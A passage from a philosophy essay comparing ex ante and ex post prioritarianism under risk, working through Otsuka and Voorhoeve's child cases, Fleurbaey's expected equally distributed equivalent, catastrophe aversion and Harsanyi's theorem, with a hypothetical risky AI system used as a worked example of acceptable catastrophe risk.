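Half a unit of expected well-being is a small loss, but ex post prioritarians would accept much larger ones. Suppose the suburb offered Cathy an even better life if she stayed healthy. With the square root, her parent should still choose the city until the well-being in that life reached about 72.5. The threshold rises to 78 with the logarithm and 111 with γ = 2, on a scale where Otsuka and Voorhoeve describe 100 as an uncommonly good life. Just below 111, choosing the city would lower Cathy's expected well-being by about 21 units.

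### Trade-offs within a life and between lives

Otsuka and Voorhoeve have two complaints about choosing the city for Cathy. One is that it goes against the interests of the only person it affects. They define well-being so that an option has higher expected well-being for Cathy exactly when someone who cared only about her, and who reasoned calmly and rationally with all the relevant information, would prefer it for her. That person would prefer the suburb. If the parent moves there and Cathy becomes disabled, the parent can still tell her that it was the best choice for her, given what anyone knew. A parent who chose the city could not say this or point to anyone else who gained.

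The other complaint is that ex post prioritarians treat a trade-off between two possible lives of one person the same as a trade-off between two people. Both futures are Cathy's, so her chance of thriving in the suburb can make up for her risk of doing badly there. Otsuka and Voorhoeve call this the unity of the individual. In the case of Ann and Ben, only Ann could gain from the suburb, and her gain does not make up for Ben's loss. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

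John Rawls accused utilitarians of ignoring the separateness of persons, because they balance gains and losses across a whole society as one person would balance their own. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accuse ex post prioritarians of the reverse mistake, applying to one person a principle that suits only a society of people with conflicting interests. They cite Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) for this comparison, although Porter defends prioritarianism. They grant that ex post prioritarians take the boundaries between people more seriously than utilitarians do in one respect, by giving more weight to helping someone whose life goes badly.

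The complaint about separate persons can hold even if the one about Cathy's interests does not. Someone might think parents should be rather cautious on their children's behalf and still think Ben has a stronger claim to the city than Cathy does. Otsuka and Voorhoeve offer a further case to show this.

Denise and Edmund would each have a life at 60 in the city. In the suburb, the local school is equally likely to have excellent sports and decent arts teaching, or decent sports and poor arts teaching. Excellent sports would raise a sporty child to 70 + *d*, where *d* is a positive amount, and poor arts teaching would lower an arty child to 50. In one scenario Denise is both sporty and arty, so only she can gain or lose. In the other, Denise is sporty and Edmund is arty, so she might gain and he might lose. With the square root as *g*, the suburb is the better choice when *d* is above these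 levels:

| Theory | Only Denise can gain or lose | Denise can gain, Edmund can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 0 | 0.43 |

Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the suburb is harder to justify when Edmund bears the risk, because he would bear it for a chance that only Denise has. An ex post prioritarian cannot agree, since the same levels of well-being occur with the same probabilities in both scenarios. An ex ante prioritarian can agree, because Edmund's expected well-being falls from 60 to 55 in the scenario where he is the arty one, while nobody's expected well-being falls in the other scenario.

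Parfit answered with a hybrid view that gives priority both to people with poor prospects and to people who end up badly off. Otsuka (2015), in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, accepts that this view explains why Edmund's case is different, and therefore defends a stronger claim, that we may give no priority at all to the bad outcome when only one person is at stake. Parfit's view conflicts with that claim because it can still favour the city for a single child.

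### Replies on behalf of the ex post prioritarian

Algander and Reisner (2016), in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*, object that Otsuka and Voorhoeve beg the question. Ex post prioritarians believe that the morally best choice can differ from the one that is best for a person, even when nobody else is involved. Anyone who assumes that the two must coincide in Cathy's case has assumed that ex post prioritarianism is false. Rabinowicz had already argued that prioritarians should reject the more general principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects. This principle is related to ex ante Pareto.

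This objection is only partly fair. A judgement about a particular case can be evidence against a theory, and prioritarians rely on one about Ben when they argue against utilitarians. But Algander and Reisner are right that the example gives no independent reason to anyone who thinks the city is right for Cathy.

Some prioritarians think a benefit matters more if the person receiving it has a worse life, even when no one else is there for comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes an argument by the philosopher Nils Holtug about a child called Friedrich, who might have a bad life or a good one. In either life he would receive a benefit worth five units of well-being. Holtug finds it intuitive that the benefit has more moral value in the bad life, because helping Friedrich is more urgent there.

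Segall (2014, *In Defense of Priority (and Equality)*) also thinks prioritarians can give attractive answers about single people, but only by giving up the Levelling Down Objection to egalitarianism. A parent who takes Cathy to the city chooses an option that improves nobody's prospects, so prioritarians who endorse this choice can't easily criticise egalitarians for seeing something good in changes that benefit nobody. Prioritarians can reply that the city would be better for Cathy if she became disabled, whereas pure levelling down is better for no one however things turn out.

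Andrew Williams suggests limiting the priority view to conflicts between people. When no claims compete, each person is entitled to the option with the highest expected well-being. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this promising because it gives the answers they want about Cathy, Ann and Ben. But this restriction violates Separability, because how much a benefit to one person matters would depend on whether somebody else had a competing claim.

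Holtug instead proposes judging choices by their actual results. If Cathy will in fact become disabled, the city is both better for her and morally better, and if she will stay healthy, the suburb is. When only one person is affected, the morally better choice is then always the one that is better for that person. But Cathy's parent doesn't know what will happen and still needs a rule for deciding, which brings back the original problem.

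Other defenders accept that Cathy's case differs from Ann and Ben's but explain the difference without giving up priority. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, follow Martin O'Neill in arguing that prioritarians can also value other things, including autonomy. If Cathy has views of her own, her parent has a reason to choose as she would. That kind of reason doesn't settle what to do for Ann and Ben together, because they would choose differently from each other.

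Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to exclude this explanation by imagining a child too young to have well-informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens reply that if we know nothing about a child's values, we can't say how good each life would be for her, unless well-being consists of goods that are the same for everyone. They therefore think the argument is a problem only for prioritarians who hold that theory of well-being. On one view of risk aversion, the argument also requires that rational people differ very little in how cautious they are.

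### What the numbers measure

Parfit did not explain how to tell whether two benefits are equal in size. Otsuka argues that prioritarians must explain this, because the explanation determines whether their view makes sense for a single person.

The usual method in decision theory comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built a scale from preferences between gambles. We can assign 0 to the worst life under consideration and 100 to the best. If a person is indifferent between having some other life for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best life and a 40% chance of the worst, the other life gets 60. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy a few axioms always prefers the gamble with the highest expected value on this scale. Otsuka applies the method to the preferences people would have if they were rational, fully informed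 and concerned only with their own good.

A scale of this kind already includes people's caution about risk. Suppose a woman is indifferent between living to 49 and a coin toss between living to 81 and dying at 25. The toss gives her 53 years on average, but she would accept fewer years for certainty. On her von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, living to 49 must therefore lie halfway between the other two lives. The square root of years lived is one such scale, giving 5 for 25 years, 7 for 49 and 9 for 81.

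If an ex post prioritarian now takes the square root of 5, 7 and 9, the toss becomes only as good as living to 47 for certain. But the woman, after careful thought about her own interests alone, judges the toss as good as living to 49. The numbers 5, 7 and 9 already reflect her caution about risk, and the prioritarian's square root adds more.

Otsuka calls this double counting and makes the same point about pain. It may be rational for people to care more about relieving a headache when their lives are going badly. If so, relief is already a larger benefit to them then, and it needs no extra moral weight. This could also explain the intuition about Friedrich, because we may say that he gets five units in both lives but still imagine a benefit that would do him more good in the bad one.

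A prioritarian could use another scale, such as years of life. An ex post prioritarian who takes the square root of years is indifferent between the toss and living to 49, as the woman is, so the conflict with her interests disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general condition. If the value of a gamble to a person is the expected value of *g* applied to their well-being, an ex post prioritarian never prefers an option that is worse for everyone in prospect.

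On this scale, the ex ante version can go against a person's interests. The woman would rather live to 51 for certain than take the toss. An ex ante prioritarian who averaged her years would choose the toss for her, because its average is 53. To avoid this, ex ante prioritarians would have to define her prospects by what the gamble is worth to her instead of by the average. The claim that they always respect an individual's interests therefore also depends on the scale.

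Making *g* match people's own caution raises a different worry, that prioritarianism may no longer differ from utilitarianism. If ex post prioritarians just add up the square roots of people's years, a utilitarian who measures well-being by the square root of years will agree with them about everything. To hold a distinct view, prioritarians need a measure of well-being that is plausible independently of their moral conclusions.

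In *Antiprioritarianism* (2015), Greaves argues that prioritarianism is two theories. "Primitivist" prioritarians start from a basic notion of how much well-being a life contains, while "Technical" prioritarians apply their weights to von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. In a 2014 talk for the *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, Greaves had argued that the intuition in favour of the worse off does not support the technical theory. This seems right, because people with this intuition are thinking about how much good something does a person, and few have in mind a number derived from gambles.

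Primitivists still have to explain how to measure well-being. Some health economists do this without gambles, by asking people how many years in full health would be as good as a longer life with an illness. Otsuka objects that the simplest form of this method treats every extra year as equally valuable, and that correcting for this usually means asking about gambles after all. Replacing the most disputed von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom doesn't help prioritarians either. In the best-known alternative, rank-dependent theory, the scale still comes from people's attitudes to risk.

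Mathematically, one can therefore add a further moral weight to a scale built from attitudes to risk, since a concave function can be applied to any set of numbers. Justifying that weight is much harder when only one person is involved. A different scale may remove the conflict between priority and the person's interests, but whoever proposes it has to say what its units measure.

### Caution on someone else's behalf

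Parfit thought there was a reason for the extra weight even when only one person is affected. In the passage Otsuka quotes, Parfit argues that when we don't know how someone would want us to act, we should avoid some risks that the person could rationally take for themselves.

Otsuka tests this with a case in which a manager must decide at once whether to transfer an employee, her nephew's parent, to the city or the suburb. The nephew faces the same uncertainty as Cathy, and his aunt doesn't know what he would want and can't ask him. Under Parfit's principle, she should choose the city, which Otsuka finds hard to believe. It may be wrong to expose others to risks just because we would accept them ourselves, but here the nephew would prefer the suburb if he thought rationally about his own good. Otsuka also supposes that the aunt has the same attitude to risk, so she would want her nephew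 to choose the suburb for her if their positions were reversed.

Another of Otsuka's examples separates priority for the worse off from ordinary caution. A medical expert finds an unconscious stranger in the wilderness who is equally likely to wake up healthy or severely disabled. A treatment would make the disability less severe, but it would cause a slight stroke if the stranger was going to be healthy. Using Cathy's numbers again, the possible outcomes are 70 or 30 without the treatment and 60 or 39 with it. An ex post prioritarian would treat the stranger, but many people who are cautious about taking risks for others would not, because they don't want to cause a stroke.

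Parfit could reply that we should be equally cautious about acting and failing to act. But this idea is less familiar than the one that made the principle attractive, and it needs its own defence.

### When everyone faces the same gamble

Governments rarely make choices that affect only one person, so the argument about Cathy might seem to have little bearing on policy. Roger Crisp, defending the priority view, asked what happens when many people face such a gamble. He was responding to the main example in the 2009 paper, in which a young adult will soon develop either a slight or a very severe impairment, with equal probability, and can have a treatment for only one of them. People considering this choice for themselves tend to be indifferent between the two treatments, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger may provide either.

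Otsuka and Voorhoeve do not extend this to a large group whose members each face the gamble independently. About half will end up very severely impaired and the other half slightly impaired. They think we should provide the treatment for the very severe impairment, because the people who need it will have a stronger claim than those who turn out better off.

Algander and Reisner remove the conflict by supposing that everyone has the same undiagnosed condition. Either all will be very severely impaired or all will be slightly impaired, so nobody will end up worse off than anyone else. By Otsuka and Voorhoeve's reasoning, it should be permissible to give the whole group the treatment for the slight impairment. Algander and Reisner's intuition is that we should choose the treatment for the very severe impairment, as an ex post prioritarian would, though they admit that this doesn't settle the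 question.

They also use an example from Rabinowicz to challenge the idea that inequality makes the difference. They argue that it is hard to believe the moral importance of a benefit to Robinson Crusoe changes as soon as Friday arrives, if the benefit has no effect on Friday. Egalitarians can reply that they believe exactly this when the benefit leaves one man worse off than the other. The two sides are then left with their earlier disagreement about Separability.

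An AI system that would either benefit everyone or kill everyone creates a gamble of the kind that Algander and Reisner describe. Suppose a government can permit such a system or forgo it. Without the system, everyone's lifetime well-being will be 75. With it, everyone will have a life at 81 if things go well and at 25 if there is a catastrophe. The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is:

| Degree of priority | Utilitarian or ex ante prioritarian | Ex post prioritarian |
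|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| γ = 1/2 (square root) | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 10.7% | 6.5% |
| γ = 2 | 10.7% | 3.6% |

At a risk of 10%, for instance, the system would raise everyone's expected well-being from 75 to 75.4. Ex ante prioritarians would permit it however much priority they give to the worse off, because everyone has the same prospects and the system improves them. Ex post prioritarians would reject it under any of the three functions. They could not justify this by appealing to the competing claims of people who end up worse off than others, because everyone would share the same fate. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's complaint about Cathy therefore applies to a whole population.

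*A new counterexample to prioritarianism* (Ord 2015) shows that prioritarians sometimes have to recommend an act that looks even worse, because it increases inequality, lowers total well-being and gives everyone poorer prospects. The AI example produces a similar result if forgoing the system would leave half the population at 75 and the other half at 74.5. At a risk of 10%, the system would still improve everyone's prospects, and there would be no inequality whatever happened, but an ex post prioritarian who uses the square root would forgo it.

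Whether this caution is a defect depends mainly on where the numbers come from. If they reflect people's own considered attitudes to risk, everyone in the example would rationally accept a risk of up to 10.7% for the better life. A government that refused a 10% risk in order to give priority to the worse off would then be acting against every citizen's interests. That is a serious defect, and it grows with the degree of priority.

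If 75, 81 and 25 are instead years of life, many people might reasonably refuse a 10% chance of dying at 25 in exchange for living to 81 rather than 75. The ex post prioritarian's caution would then be a merit, because it would be closer to what people want for themselves. A utilitarian or an ex ante prioritarian who averaged the years would be too willing to gamble.

Some good reasons for caution have nothing to do with priority. The people who build an AI system usually impose its risks on others without asking them, and some of them would refuse even a favourable gamble. But concern about consent doesn't always lead to the same choice as concern about bad outcomes. For example, a defensive AI system might make everyone's life slightly worse if no catastrophe came but much less bad if one did. Ex post prioritarians could favour deploying it for the same reason that they would treat the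 stranger in the wilderness, while someone mainly concerned about consent might oppose it.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection also has less force if an AI catastrophe would leave survivors, because Otsuka and Voorhoeve would then give extra weight to the victims' claims.

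## Thought experiments about several people: when fates are opposed or shared

A policy can give several people the same prospects and still lead to very different results, depending on how their risks are linked. One person may do well exactly when another does badly, or everyone may do well or badly together. Otsuka and Voorhoeve use a pair of cases to argue that this difference matters morally and that prioritarians can't explain why.

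### Two children with opposed fates

In the Anticorrelated Case, a parent has two children, Frank and Gwyneth. Exactly one of them will become disabled, and each has a 50% chance of being that child. The parent must choose between the city and the suburb before finding out which one it will be. The levels of well-being are the same as for Ann and Ben:

| Option | Frank, if he is disabled | Gwyneth, if Frank is disabled | Frank, if Gwyneth is disabled | Gwyneth, if she is disabled |
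|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 39 | 60 | 60 | 39 |
| Suburb | 30 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

Each child's expected well-being is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, as it was for the only child, Cathy. An ex ante prioritarian therefore chooses the suburb, however much priority they give to the worse off. An ex post prioritarian who measures moral value by the square root of well-being chooses the city, because the total moral value is 13.99 there and 13.84 in the suburb, whichever child is disabled.

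Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parent should choose the city. They grant that the suburb is the better bet for both children, and that the parent could truthfully say so to whichever child becomes disabled. But the parent knows that one child will be disabled and the other healthy. Moving to the suburb will raise the healthy child from 60 units to 70 and lower the disabled child from 39 to 30.

They explain this in terms of competing claims, which arise when what is better for one person is worse for another. The strength of a claim depends on how much the person stands to gain and how well off they would otherwise be, compared with the other claimant. Ann and Ben's claims compete from the start, because Ann's prospects are better in the suburb and Ben's are better in the city. Frank and Gwyneth both have better prospects in the suburb, but once one of them is disabled, that child would be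 better off in the city and the other in the suburb. Ex ante prioritarians overlook this conflict because they compare only prospects.

Their choice also depends, oddly, on the parent not knowing which child will be disabled. If a doctor named the child, an ex ante prioritarian would switch to the city, whichever child it was. The parent can work this out in advance, so it is hard to see why not knowing the name should be a reason to choose the suburb.

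The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives an example on a much larger scale. Suppose climate change will either help people at extreme latitudes and harm people at low latitudes, or do the reverse. In both scenarios, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than it would have been without climate change. But since everyone might gain or lose, it is possible that nobody's expected well-being falls. Someone who considers only each person's prospects would then have to call the change harmless, despite knowing that the outcome will be bad.

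An ex ante prioritarian can reply that we often accept policies that are certain to harm someone, provided they improve everyone's prospects. A mass vaccination programme may be certain to kill a few people nobody can identify beforehand. But an ex post prioritarian supports vaccination too, because the people it saves would otherwise have been as badly off as the people it kills, and there are more of them. Frank and Gwyneth's case is harder for the ex ante prioritarian because the suburb benefits the child who would have been better off anyway.

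### Two children with a shared fate

In the Correlated Case, the children are Helen and Isaac. Either both will become disabled or neither will, and the two possibilities are equally likely:

| Option | Helen, if both are healthy | Isaac, if both are healthy | Helen, if both are disabled | Isaac, if both are disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 60 | 39 | 39 |
| Suburb | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |

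Each child's prospects are the same as Frank's and Gwyneth's, so an ex ante prioritarian again chooses the suburb. An ex post prioritarian again chooses the city, and the expected totals are still 13.99 and 13.84.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that ex post prioritarianism gives exactly as much reason to choose the city here as in the Anticorrelated Case. They think there is less reason here, because Helen and Isaac never have competing claims. Both would be better off in the city if they are disabled and in the suburb if they are healthy. There is also no inequality between them, whereas Frank and Gwyneth always end up unequal, and moving to the suburb widens their gap from 21 units to 40.

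Ex ante prioritarians choose the suburb for Helen and Isaac, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve would, but like ex post prioritarians, they treat the two cases alike. Both theories add up values person by person, so the total doesn't depend on how one person's luck is connected with another's.

Prioritarians can reply that it shouldn't have any effect. If Helen becomes disabled in the suburb, her life will be at 30, and the fact that Isaac's is at 30 too won't make hers any better. She had the same chance of this result as Gwyneth did, and lost as much by not living in the city. Someone who accepts Separability will see no reason to help Gwyneth more than Helen. So the case is most convincing to people who already think that comparisons between people matter.

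It also leaves out everyone except the two children. If Helen and Isaac were both disabled, they would still be worse off than most other people, which gives an egalitarian who counts everyone some reason to choose the city. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be closer to a pure case of shared fate, because no luckier group would survive.

### Mixed views

Parfit's hybrid view could take the form of a weighted average of the ex post and ex ante totals, although Parfit didn't settle how to balance the two. With the square root, the city scores higher for Frank and Gwyneth if the ex post total gets more than about a third of the weight.

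Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider this mixed view more plausible than either ex ante or ex post prioritarianism alone. It explains why Edmund's case differs from Denise's, and it can protect whichever of Frank and Gwyneth becomes disabled. But the same one-third threshold applies to Helen and Isaac, since neither part of the average changes between the two cases. It applies to Cathy too. Fleurbaey objects that any mixture of an ex ante and an ex post method has the drawbacks of both.

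Andrew Williams does treat the cases differently, because he reserves priority for conflicts between people. When claims compete, he applies *g* to final well-being, as an ex post prioritarian does. On his view, the parent should therefore choose the city for Frank and Gwyneth, but the suburb for Helen and Isaac, whose claims never compete.

It is unclear on this view how much claims must compete before the weights apply. Suppose a risky technology would either benefit everyone or kill everyone, so that no claims compete. Now suppose one person has a bunker and would survive to enjoy the benefits even if everyone else died. That person's claim to have the technology would compete with the claims of its victims. If a single competing claim triggered the weights for everyone, one survivor could make a permissible risk impermissible. Making the weights depend on the extent of the conflict would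 avoid this, but the theory would then need a way to measure conflict.

### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey proposes a method that responds to linked fates more smoothly. It starts from the equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as a given unequal distribution. In an illustration by Otsuka and Voorhoeve, the suburb, with Ann at 70 and Ben at 30, might be as good as a town where both children have 45. The city, with the children at 60 and 39, might be as good as a town where both have 47, which would make it better than the suburb.

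A priority function can supply these figures. We average *g* over the population and then convert the result back into well-being with the inverse function, *g*⁻¹. The inverse of the square root is squaring, so the EDE is about 47.9 in the suburb and 48.9 in the city. When the outcome is uncertain, we calculate the EDE of each possible outcome and take the expected value. For a population of *n* people:

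**Expected EDE:** value = Σₛ *p*(*s*) · *g*⁻¹( (1/*n*) · Σᵢ *g*( *w*ᵢ(*s*) ) )

Frank and Gwyneth will end up at the same two levels as Ann and Ben whatever happens, so the city has the higher expected EDE, 48.9 to 47.9. Helen and Isaac will always be equal, so the EDE of each outcome is their shared level of well-being. The expected EDE is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, so the suburb ranks higher.

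Fleurbaey's method agrees with ex post prioritarianism when the final pattern of well-being is known and the only uncertainty is who will have which level. It agrees with ex ante prioritarianism when, in each possible outcome, everyone is equally well off. Fleurbaey argues that a population without any inequality is like one person taking a risk, so we should respect what is in everyone's interest. However, the method violates Separability, because the well-being of people whom a choice doesn't affect can change which option is better.

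| View | Frank and Gwyneth (opposed fates) | Helen and Isaac (shared fate) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Suburb | Suburb |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Suburb | Suburb |
| Ex post prioritarian | City | City |
| Hybrid, equal weights | City | City |
| Williams's view | City | Suburb |
| Expected EDE | City | Suburb |

The expected EDE does less well with Denise and Edmund. With the square root, it favors the suburb when *d* is above 0.44. This threshold is the same whether Denise or Edmund might lose, because the outcomes are equally unequal in both scenarios. Otsuka and Voorhoeve therefore add a concern for equality of prospects. They argue that an inequality is less unfair when the person who ends up worse off had a chance of being better off, and Edmund had no such chance.

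### A catastrophe that kills everyone, or only some

The AI system in the earlier example would raise everyone's lifetime well-being from 75 to 81 if things went well, and leave them at 25 if there was a catastrophe. We can compare two versions of it. One has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The other is certain to kill a random tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, while everybody else gets the life at 81. Each person has a 10% chance of dying in both versions, and expected well-being of 75.4. With the square root as *g*, the verdicts are:

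| View | 10% chance that everyone dies | A random tenth are certain to die |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permit | Permit |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Permit | Permit |
| Ex post prioritarian | Forgo | Forgo |
| Hybrid, equal weights | Forgo | Forgo |
| Williams's view | Permit | Forgo |
| Expected EDE | Permit | Forgo |

The second version is the Anticorrelated Case for a whole planet. As long as nobody knows who will die, an ex ante prioritarian has to permit a system that is certain to kill a tenth of humanity, however much priority they give to the worse off. If somebody published a list of the victims, an ex ante prioritarian who uses the square root would forbid the system, whoever was on it. I find this the most serious objection to the ex ante version, because we know in advance how many people would die, how many would survive, and how well off each group would be.

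The first version resembles the Correlated Case. Everyone would wish the government had forgone the system if the catastrophe came, and would be glad to have it otherwise. Nobody would gain from anyone else's death, so there would be no competing claims to settle with Williams's weights and no inequality to lower the EDE. On both views, the strength of priority for the worse off therefore doesn't affect how much risk is acceptable, and the limit is 10.7%, the same as for a utilitarian.

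Many catastrophes would fall between these extremes. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked in its survey about any event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If the people at risk have the levels 81 and 25, the expected EDE gives each expected death 26% more weight in a catastrophe that kills a tenth of them than in one that kills them all. With γ = 2, it gives each expected death about 2.6 times as much weight. For ex ante and ex post prioritarians, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once each person's risk is fixed.

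Even extinction would not be a perfectly shared fate, because people would die at different ages. If a catastrophe killed a 25-year-old and a 64-year-old who would both have lived to 81, their average well-being would fall by 36.5 and their EDE by 38.75. The inequality between the victims restores a little of the priority for the young, but the fall in average well-being accounts for most of the fall in EDE.

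Paying for safety can also create competing claims. Take the earlier policy that lowers a well-off person's risk from 5% to 4%, and suppose the cost falls on the poor person fixed at 25, who is not at risk. With the square root, the largest acceptable loss to the poor person is:

| View | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.56 |
| Ex post prioritarian, or Williams's view | 0.40 |
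| Expected EDE | 0.35 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 0.32 |

The EDE figure is lower than the ex post one because a catastrophe that brought the well-off person down to 25 would also remove the inequality between the two people. The Levelling Down Objection targets this implication. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that levelling down is good in one respect, but anyone persuaded by the objection will not want equality between a poor person and a dead one to count against preventing the death.

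### One certain death, or an even chance of two

An example with two people shows exactly how the theories differ. Each will have a life at 81 if they survive and at 25 if they die. One hazard has a 50% chance of killing both and otherwise kills neither. Another is certain to kill exactly one of them, with equal chances for each. A third gives each person a separate 50% risk. The expected number of deaths is one in every case:

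| Hazard | Chance that nobody dies | Ex ante value | Ex post value | Expected EDE | Expected logarithm of the ex post total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both die or neither does | 50% | 14.56 | 14 | 53 | 2.60 |
| Separate risks | 25% | 14.56 | 14 | 51 | 2.62 |
| Exactly one dies | 0% | 14.56 | 14 | 49 | 2.64 |

Both kinds of prioritarian are indifferent between the hazards. The expected EDE is highest when the two people share their fate. In the last column, we apply a further concave function, here the logarithm, to the ex post total for each outcome. The certain single death then ranks best.

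The difference comes from how much loss each theory assigns to a second death. The sum of the square roots is 18 if both people live, 14 if one dies and 10 if both die, so an ex post prioritarian counts each death as the same loss. The EDE falls from 81 to 49 with the first death and from 49 to 25 with the second, a smaller drop. The logarithm of the total falls by 0.25 with the first death and 0.34 with the second. A theory favours concentrating deaths in one event if the second death adds less loss than the first, and spreading them out if it adds more.

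The theories also differ in how high a chance of both people dying they would accept to avoid one certain death. For a prioritarian of either kind, one certain death with an unknown victim is as bad as a 50% chance that both people die. The equivalent chance is 57% under the expected EDE and 43% under the expected logarithm.

Fleurbaey derives the same order for the expected EDE in a larger population, where two people are at risk and the rest are safe. Part of this order is attractive, since a hazard that is certain to kill someone seems worse than one that may well kill nobody. Fleurbaey concedes that preferring a shared fate to separate risks is less intuitive, but regards the contrary intuition as an illusion. People fear that a disaster for one generation will prevent later ones from existing, which can't happen in a model that already includes everyone who will ever live.

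### Catastrophe aversion and equal risks

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for spreading a given expected number of deaths over smaller events. Adler and colleagues use Ralph Keeney's formal definition from 1980, which compares hazards that kill either a fixed number of people or nobody. Someone averse to catastrophes in this sense would rather have ten people die for certain than face a 1% chance of a thousand deaths.

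Adler and colleagues show that utilitarianism, cost-benefit analysis and both standard versions of prioritarianism lack this property. They imagine as many equally likely states of the world as there are people. Under one policy, a different person dies in each state. Under another, everyone dies in one state and nobody dies in the others. Each person's risk is the same under both policies, and all these methods rank the policies equally.

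They also prove that applying a strictly concave function to the ex post total, as in the last column of the table, produces catastrophe aversion when people are equally wealthy. The EDE fails the test because it applies a convex function to the prioritarian total. If the prioritarian function is the square root, for example, the EDE squares the average of the square roots.

Catastrophe aversion has a drawback when everyone shares the same gamble. If we apply the square root to each person and then the logarithm to the total, the highest acceptable risk for the AI system that might kill everyone falls from 8.5% to 6.5%. The logarithm adds to the caution that Otsuka and Voorhoeve already find excessive and moves the decision further from what would give each person the best prospects.

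Evidence that people want this extra caution is mixed. Deaths in disasters such as plane crashes and nuclear accidents attract more concern than the same number of separate deaths, and some government agencies allow for catastrophe aversion. But the surveys that Adler and colleagues cite, published between 1995 and 2010, suggest that the public does not support valuing each life more when a risk is catastrophic. These surveys are weak evidence about extinction, which would also prevent future lives.

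Keeney's best-known result is that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for equal risks. The reason is easy to see with two people whose risks are independent. The probability that both die is the product of their risks, and for a given sum, a product is largest when the two numbers are equal:

| Risks of the two people | Chance that both die | Ex ante value | Ex post value | Expected EDE | Expected logarithm of the ex post total |
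|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0% | 14.00 | 14 | 49.0 | 2.639 |
| 90% and 10% | 9% | 14.22 | 14 | 49.7 | 2.631 |
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 14.56 | 14 | 51.0 | 2.618 |

Making the risks fairer raises the chance that both people die from zero to 25%. Someone who is averse to catastrophes would rather have one known person die for certain and the other be safe. Fleurbaey sees this preference for concentrating danger on a few people as a reason to reject catastrophe aversion.

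The conflict depends on the risks being independent. If the two people draw lots to decide who will die, each has a 50% risk and they cannot both die, so both preferences are satisfied. Adler and colleagues build on Keeney's analysis and on later work by Luc Bovens and Fleurbaey, which also assumes independence. They show that when risks are independent and people are equally wealthy, an ex ante prioritarian favours the more catastrophic of two policies as a side effect of preferring equal risks. When the risks are linked and everyone's chance of dying is the same under both policies, the ex ante prioritarian has no preference.

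An AI catastrophe that would kill everyone already exposes people to equal risks, but ways of reducing the danger may not. Suppose the probability of such a catastrophe is 10%. A government can lower it to 9.9%, or build a refuge where 1% of the population would survive and still have lives at 81. Either measure saves a thousandth of the population in expectation. With the square root, the theories compare them as follows:

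| View | Better measure |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Equally good |
| Ex post prioritarian | Equally good |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Equally good if a later lottery fills the refuge; otherwise the lower probability, by about 2% |
| Expected EDE | The lower probability, by 39% |
| Expected logarithm of the ex post total | The refuge, by 36% |

Many people would choose the refuge because its survivors could have descendants. That reason does not apply if the population is fixed. In that case, neither standard version of prioritarianism treats a risk of everyone dying together as worse than the same individual risks spread over separate events, and the shared risk is better by the expected EDE.

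## Axioms and theorems: what each version must give up

People who disagree about particular cases can still compare the two versions by their axioms, the general principles that a rule for ranking options should satisfy. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off must reject at least one of several plausible axioms about risk, and ex ante and ex post prioritarians reject different ones.

### Harsanyi's theorem

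The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known result in 1955. He assumed that a prospect is better for a person exactly when it gives that person higher expected well-being. He also made two assumptions about what is better overall. The first is expected utility theory, on which every outcome has some amount of moral value and the best option has the highest expected moral value. The second is a form of ex ante Pareto, on which two options are equally good if everyone has the same expected well-being under both.

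Harsanyi showed that the moral value of an outcome must then be a weighted sum of people's well-being. If everyone counts equally, the weights are equal and the result is utilitarianism.

A case from Adler shows why this leaves no room for priority. A coin toss will give one of two people, Lillian and Maya, a life at well-being level 70 and the other a life at 30. Each has an expected well-being of 50, so ex ante Pareto implies that the toss is as good as a life at 50 for both. If it makes no moral difference which of them does better, the two possible results are equally good, and expected utility theory implies that the toss is as good as either result. Lives at 70 and 30 must therefore be as good as two lives at 50, a utilitarian conclusion that prioritarians reject.

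In *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, Alexandrie (2023) notes that many philosophers see the theorem as a strong argument against prioritarians who accept expected utility theory. Others, including Rabinowicz, respond by rejecting ex ante Pareto.

### The conflict between dominance and ex ante Pareto

Adler shows that the conflict remains even if prioritarians replace expected utility theory, which is controversial, with dominance, a much weaker axiom. Dominance requires only that one option is better than another if every outcome it might have is better than every outcome the other might have.

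Suppose that instead of the toss, Lillian and Maya could each have a life at 49:

| Option | Lillian, if heads | Maya, if heads | Lillian, if tails | Maya, if tails | Expected well-being of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Equal | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

With the square root as *g*, two lives at 49 have a moral value of 14, and lives at 70 and 30 have a moral value of 13.84. The equal option has the better outcome however the coin lands, so it is better by dominance. But the unequal option gives both people higher expected well-being, so ex ante Pareto implies that it is better. No rule that ranks outcomes this way can satisfy both axioms.

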